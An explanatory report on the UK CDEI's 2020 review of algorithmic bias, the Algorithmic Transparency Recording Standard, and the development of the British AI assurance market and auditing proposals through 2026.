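Recruiters used algorithms at every stage of hiring, from placing adverts to scoring video interviews. They were ahead of the other sectors in collecting data on applicants' characteristics, and most of the companies the CDEI interviewed checked their tools for bias. But few had outsiders confirm the results, and there was no UK guidance on what to check. Some employers rejected applicants automatically and rarely offered the human review that the data protection regulator called for in its guidance. The CDEI also worried about disabled applicants, such as people with speech impediments whose video interviews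 were scored by software. Older hiring methods weren't fair either. Earlier British research had found that applicants from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60 per cent more applications to get a positive response.

Financial firms had used statistics for much longer. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed almost 300 of them in 2019, and two-thirds of the 106 that replied used machine learning. But for credit scores, most banks kept to simpler models that they could explain. Few held enough data on customers' characteristics to test for bias thoroughly. One major bank could test by sex and age, but the CDEI found no agreed threshold for acceptable bias.

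The CDEI also ran an online experiment on lending with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Participants moved money away from banks that used algorithms to decide on loans, and moved twice as much when they learned that the algorithm used social media data or information that could stand in for sex or ethnicity. Some thought it was fair to use such information if it made the decision more accurate. The experiment measured what people found acceptable, not whether the banks treated anyone unfairly.

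Police use was more uneven. The Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, sent information requests to every force in England and Wales and interviewed more than 60 people for the CDEI. Twelve of the 43 forces were using or developing software to predict where crime would happen, and a few forces scored individuals. Durham's system, for example, estimated whether someone would commit an offence within two years. The CDEI knew of no evidence that a British police algorithm was racially biased, but few people had looked for any. Police data carried a clear risk of bias, since officers stopped and searched Black people 9.7 times as often as white people. Forces had no national guidance, and the CDEI asked the Home Office to settle who was responsible for it.

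In local government, the CDEI could not establish how many councils used algorithms. The Guardian had found that at least 140 of 408 councils had contracts for software to detect benefit fraud, identify children at risk or allocate school places. Researchers at Cardiff University had sent freedom of information requests, but a fifth were delayed or went unanswered. Councils hold more data on some groups than others, which can distort predictions about who needs attention. In child protection, false alarms and missed cases are both serious. Some councils had decided against new tools because they could not afford to help everyone the tools would identify.

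### The exam results

The CDEI had finished most of its work when a dispute over exam grades made algorithms front-page news. After the pandemic prevented exams in 2020, the authorities combined teachers' assessments with a statistical model meant to keep grades in line with earlier years. Critics said the model disadvantaged poorer pupils, and the authorities scrapped the results, as the law firm Freshfields (2020) recounted.

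The CDEI added a short case study that set out several kinds of fairness at stake. Grades should be comparable between years and schools, should not widen gaps between groups, and should reflect each pupil's own ability and effort. These aims can conflict. For example, a rule that keeps a school's results near their usual level may give too low a grade to a pupil who is much better than the school's previous pupils.

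The case study did not assess whether Ofqual, the exams regulator that Taylor also chaired, had chosen well. According to a note in the review, Taylor took no part in changes to the final version after the dispute, and the CDEI had no direct role in assessing Ofqual's approach. That was a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest, but it meant that the government's advisers on algorithmic bias gave no verdict on the year's most prominent British example.

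The exam dispute changed public opinion less than the headlines suggested. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults in late July, before the results, and again in mid-October. The share who knew that algorithms might help make decisions about them rose from 57 to 62 per cent. Among those people, the share who objected in principle rose from 19 to 23 per cent. But the pollsters had asked whether people minded a machine's involvement "as long as" the decision was fair and accurate, and the dispute was about whether the exam decisions had been fair and accurate.

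### Making public bodies say what they use

The CDEI made 17 recommendations. It wanted the equality regulator to build the capacity to investigate algorithms, official statisticians to open up more data for testing bias, and standard government contracts to require ongoing fairness checks. It also called for industry standards and professional services to support this work.

Its most ambitious proposal was a mandatory transparency duty, which would require every public body to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on a significant decision about a person. The duty would cover a risk score that helps determine whether someone gets a service. It would not cover a chatbot that suggests a web page, because that has little effect on anyone's life, or software that types a standard letter after an official has decided, because that has no influence on the decision.

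Public bodies would have to explain why they had chosen to use the algorithm, what type it was, how staff used it and what they had done to treat people fairly. The CDEI allowed an exemption for national security. It thought bodies could leave out some detail to protect commercial secrets and stop fraudsters from gaming a system.

The CDEI reasoned that people can change banks but usually cannot avoid dealing with the state. They could already request much of this information, but only if they knew an algorithm was involved. The CDEI wanted the duty to be compulsory partly because no department liked to go first. The centre did not ask for figures on how each group fared, so a public body could comply fully without showing that its decisions were fair.

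### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The government took up the idea a year later, in November 2021, when it published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing an algorithmic tool in a public record. The CDEI developed the standard's online hub with the Central Digital and Data Office, another government unit, according to IAPP's *UK CDDO, CDEI create Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*.

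Each record has two parts, a plain summary for the public and details for experts, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard -ATRS- (Estándar de Registro de Transparencia Algorítmica)*, a guide to the scheme from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes. Records describe a tool's data and technology, how the organisation manages the risks, and what part trained staff play in decisions, as Computer Weekly explained in *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*.

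The scheme was voluntary at first, and few organisations took part. Its team told the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation that pilots in 2022 had produced six reports, from central government, police forces and regulators. The low uptake bore out the CDEI's doubts about relying on voluntary transparency.

Publication became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports a total of 125 records in April 2026. According to the article, departments met the government's commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year.

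That is a real improvement on six, but the promise was narrow. It left out arm's-length bodies, although the duty covers them, and covered only tools the government itself had identified, so the total cannot show how many are missing. The article is also a sympathetic source, since it promotes the work of a Canadian centre that has been helping the government improve the standard.

The larger shortfall is that police forces and councils, which made up two of the CDEI's four sectors, can still choose whether to publish anything. The CDEI wanted the duty to cover the whole public sector.

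## What is AI assurance, and what is Buckley's part in the case for it?

Most people who read a public record of an algorithm cannot tell whether it is accurate. The CDEI took up this wider problem in its programme on AI assurance. In the first of three blog posts, *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), it argued that the people who buy, use and regulate AI systems often lack the information or specialist knowledge to judge whether a system is trustworthy, so they need someone else to supply evidence they can rely on.

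The CDEI compared this with buying a ready meal. Shoppers cannot inspect the factory, but they can trust the meal if the farms, the manufacturer and the supermarket all work to standards that others check. Its AI example was an employer that buys a ready-made recruitment tool. Both the employer and the applicants need to be able to trust the tool, and may need to know what data the developer trained it on.

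They need to know different things. In the second post, *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), the CDEI described six roles, which fit the recruitment case well. The developer has to show that the tool complies with the law. The employer's managers need evidence that it is good enough to buy, and then have to answer for it to regulators and their own board. Recruiters need to know enough to use its scores with confidence and explain them to applicants, and applicants need to understand enough to exercise their rights. Regulators want to test whether the tool follows their rules, while ministers want companies to obey the law without holding back economic growth.

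These interests can conflict. If the tool turns out to be unfair, the developer can blame the employer for using it badly, and the employer can blame the developer for not making it work. The CDEI thought both might be responsible, but that regulators had not yet given enough guidance to settle the question. The other conflict was over how much risk to accept for the sake of innovation. The CDEI hoped that assurance would ease this conflict by making both sellers and buyers more confident. That is plausible when a system passes its tests, but a developer whose product fails still has a reason to wish it had not been tested.

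### Tools from other fields

The CDEI looked for methods in finance, health and safety, and construction. It found that people used "audit" to mean two things. In a compliance audit, which comes from accounting, someone reviews an organisation's records and procedures against a set of rules. In a bias audit, which comes from research on discrimination, a tester gives a system inputs and examines its outputs. For example, the tester might submit two equally good CVs, one with a white British-sounding name and one with a South Asian-sounding name.

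Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, service, organisation or person it tested met a standard. Accreditation is a check that the testers and certifiers are competent. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), for example, accredits laboratories that test for asbestos. An impact assessment is an attempt to anticipate the effects of a policy or system, and organisations often carry out their own.

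In the third post, *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the CDEI divided these tools into two types. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard, so it needs a clear standard and an independent checker. It includes compliance audits, certification and accreditation. Risk assurance, which includes bias audits and impact assessments, is a more open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. It depends on judgement, and the CDEI thought outsiders could help but did not have to be independent.

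The distinction is useful because each family misses things the other can find. A recruitment tool might meet every written standard and still give low scores to applicants with speech impediments, if nobody thought to write a standard about them. An open-ended assessment might find that problem, but it doesn't give another employer a simple way to compare two products. The CDEI therefore wanted developers to look for problems themselves and then have an outsider test the result.

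It was less convincing about independence. Eight months later the CDEI itself warned that companies' own assurance would often not be enough to justify other people's trust, because of their commercial interests. That also applies to risk assurance when a company wants others to rely on its findings.

### What Buckley did

The programme began in 2020, when Buckley was executive director. The three posts appeared on 15, 16 and 17 April 2021, shortly before he left. The CDEI published its main proposals on 8 December 2021, about four months after his successor was due to start. The OECD's AI policy site lists Ghazi Ahamat, the CDEI's former head of AI assurance, as a lead author, and Christopher Thomas's London School of Economics page lists him as a co-author.

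Buckley ran the CDEI when it took up AI assurance, but he does not appear to have published anything on the subject under his own name. In a 2019 speech reported by Global Government Forum, he argued that AI depends on public trust, which is close to the CDEI's case for assurance. However, an audit could not settle the dilemmas about privacy and insurance that he raised in the same speech.

### The 2021 roadmap

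*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) set out the CDEI's vision of a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem in the UK within five years, by December 2026. The CDEI used "ecosystem" to mean the firms, standards, professional bodies and regulators that together make assurance possible.

The CDEI also published an extended version with more of the reasoning. It distinguished between trust, meaning that people believe in a system, and trustworthiness, meaning that the system deserves that belief. People may suffer harm if they trust a bad system, and they lose the benefits of a good one if they distrust it. Assurance is supposed to make people's trust match a system's trustworthiness, by finding out whether the system is trustworthy and explaining the evidence to the people who need it.

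The CDEI took the structure of such a check from accountancy, where an assurance engagement has five elements. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a recruitment tool treats women fairly. First, the check involves three parties: the developer, an auditor who examines the tool and the employer who relies on the result. Second, they agree what to examine, such as the proportions of men and women the tool selects. Third, they need criteria, such as a measure of fairness and a level that counts as acceptable. Fourth, the auditor gathers enough relevant and reliable evidence. Fifth, the auditor states a conclusion.

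The third element was usually missing in AI. The CDEI said that existing AI "audits" had no commonly accepted standards and were more like advice, because they relied so heavily on the auditor's judgement. Its bias review had already found that reasonable measures of fairness can contradict one another. The CDEI now suggested that standards bodies should agree on fewer ways to measure bias and let the acceptable level depend on the context.

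The other priority was a standard for how organisations manage AI. The CDEI pointed out that early sustainability certificates had covered farming practices, which are easier to observe than their environmental effects. But a well-managed company can still produce a biased tool, so the CDEI also wanted performance tests. It warned that those tests show only whether a system meets its specification, while most accidents involving software come from flawed or unsafe requirements.

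The rest of the plan depended on other organisations:

- Companies that build or buy AI would work out which risks they were responsible for and demand evidence about them.
- A market of independent firms would supply that evidence.
- Professional and accreditation bodies would "check the checkers".
- Regulators would turn their concerns into requirements that an assessor could test.
- Companies would open their systems to independent researchers, as some already did in cyber security by paying people who reported flaws.

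The CDEI promised a practical guide, support for a new AI Standards Hub and a forum where professional and accreditation bodies could plan an AI assurance profession. It hoped assurance would become an industry like cyber security, which employed 43,000 people in the UK in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

### The CDEI's own doubts

The CDEI warned that companies, which were buying assurance mainly to protect their reputations, might choose checks that made them look good and ignore more serious risks, a practice known as "ethics washing". It said some would refuse to show auditors their models and data for fear of losing trade secrets. It also warned that an auditor who promised certainty about something uncertain, such as a system's effect on society, could make people less careful and so increase the harm.

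Established systems of assurance fail too. Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures during tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to mortgage-backed securities that proved almost worthless. The CDEI argued that a good ecosystem makes such failures rare, provided that people keep watching and do not rely on a fixed set of tests.

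It also noted that regulators may need specific rules to enforce, but ministers may not want to set them, either because it is too early or because they think the state should not decide some questions, such as what is fair. Without rules, companies have less reason to pay for a check, and auditors have less to check against.

### A larger market of uncertain quality

Three years later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its first survey of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy. The market was larger relative to economic activity than those in the United States, Germany and France. Of the 524 firms, 84 specialised in assurance, compared with 17 in a government study the year before. DSIT took the increase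 as a sign of rapid growth, but some of it may come from differences in how the two studies counted firms.

By this measure, the CDEI had been right that an industry would develop. But AI developers were the largest group of suppliers, at 225 of the 524. They know their systems best, but they also profit from selling AI. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance only from a developer. One participant wanted "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". The groups had only 35 people in total, so they help explain why people want independent assurance but cannot show how many do.

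DSIT also found that the quality of assurance services was unclear, because nobody had a system for checking whether they identified and reduced harm. It cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that 38 per cent of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could lead to harm. As in 2021, buyers sought assurance mostly to protect their reputations. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94 per cent had heard of compliance audits but only 62 per cent had heard of bias audits. Forty-four per cent felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing UK rules.

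Uncertainty about future rules also held back demand. Some British buyers looked to foreign laws, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, to decide what assurance they needed. In 2024 the government said it intended to put binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. But in September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). The problem the CDEI identified in 2021 therefore remains.

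The government's forecasts for the industry differ widely. In 2024 DSIT thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gave a figure of more than £18.8 billion if the country removed barriers to using AI. The government also counted 161 UK-based assurance firms, which suggests that most of the 524 are based abroad. These figures don't show whether assurance makes AI safer, because firms that sell poor audits add to them too.

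### Who checks the auditors?

The 2025 roadmap was the government's main response to the problem of quality. In it, the government considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting their firms, and chose to begin with the people.

The government argued against certifying methods because the standards were too new. A certificate might imply that experts agreed when they did not, and it could soon be out of date. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government cited an established scheme for cyber security products in which approval took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. The same shortage of standards was an obstacle to accrediting firms.

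The management standard that the CDEI prioritised in 2021 has progressed further. By July 2025 the British Standards Institution was certifying organisations against this standard, ISO 42001, according to *What is AI assurance in practice*, an article from the accountants' professional body, ICAEW. But UKAS was still piloting accreditation for the bodies that issue such certificates. These certificates cover how an organisation manages AI, so an employer could not use one to prove that a particular recruitment tool is fair.

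Judging what a tool produces remains difficult. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of public services, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort 1,200 questions to the prime minister into 21 policy topics. The researchers compared eight configurations of the system, checked its answers against those of human coders, and ran it five times without changing anything. Each check can detect a different fault. A model could match the human coders closely on average and still put some questions under a different topic each time it ran. This could matter even where an official makes the final decision, because the sorting affects what evidence the official sees.

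To build a profession, DSIT planned a consortium of professional bodies and the organisations responsible for standards and accreditation. In its first year the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, help define the skills that assurance requires, and work out what information auditors need from the companies they examine. Certification or registration of individuals might follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. It abolished DSIT ten months after publishing the plan.

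The idea of a profession was already under discussion. *Going pro* (2025), a study of professionalisation by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, had appeared two months before the roadmap. There is a gap in training. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for DSIT found that auditors need to understand AI's effects on society as well as its technical workings, but had no clear route into the work and mostly learned it from their employers.

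Better training should reduce honest mistakes, but it does much less about auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them, or about companies that withhold their data. A voluntary code may persuade auditors to turn down bad work, but the company can then hire someone less scrupulous, so the work on access to information may matter more. Yet here too the government proposed only to draw up guidelines and consider later how to implement them.

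Impressive documents can also be poor assurance. *Understanding* (2026) warns that people can now generate assurance documents quickly, and that these may look coherent even if those who rely on them do not understand them. Such documents can give a false impression that someone has checked the system and has it under control. The paper proposes that documents set out their assumptions, reasoning and remaining risks so that others can challenge them. That would help a regulator with the time and expertise to read them closely, but it would do less for the employer in the CDEI's example, who wanted assurance because they could not judge the tool themselves.

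### Levels of assurance for the most capable AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent answer to the problem of weak audits, though it concerns the companies that build the most capable AI systems rather than the recruitment tools and similar products that the CDEI had in mind. It proposes that independent auditors should examine a whole company, including its security, its decisions about safety and the AI it uses only internally. The paper came from AVERI, an institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage. Fortune covered the institute's launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The paper's many listed co-authors include Adrian Weller, a former member of the CDEI's board, but not Buckley. The paper notes that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

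They defined four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit would know how much confidence to place in it. At the first level, which is roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at its risks. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Their paper recommended the first level for all developers of frontier AI and said the most advanced should soon reach the second.

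The proposal addresses several of the weaknesses in the British plans. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also suggests exploring ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on their clients. Each audit would state the conditions under which its conclusions held and would lapse when those conditions changed, because an AI system can change within days.

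Someone has to impose these safeguards. The authors suggested that governments could require audits when they buy AI, and that insurers could give companies another reason to accept them. They also acknowledged that the number of auditors would have to grow quickly without a fall in quality, which is the problem Britain has been trying to solve since 2021. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and an audit at the recommended second level could not rule out the kind of deception that Volkswagen practised on its testers.
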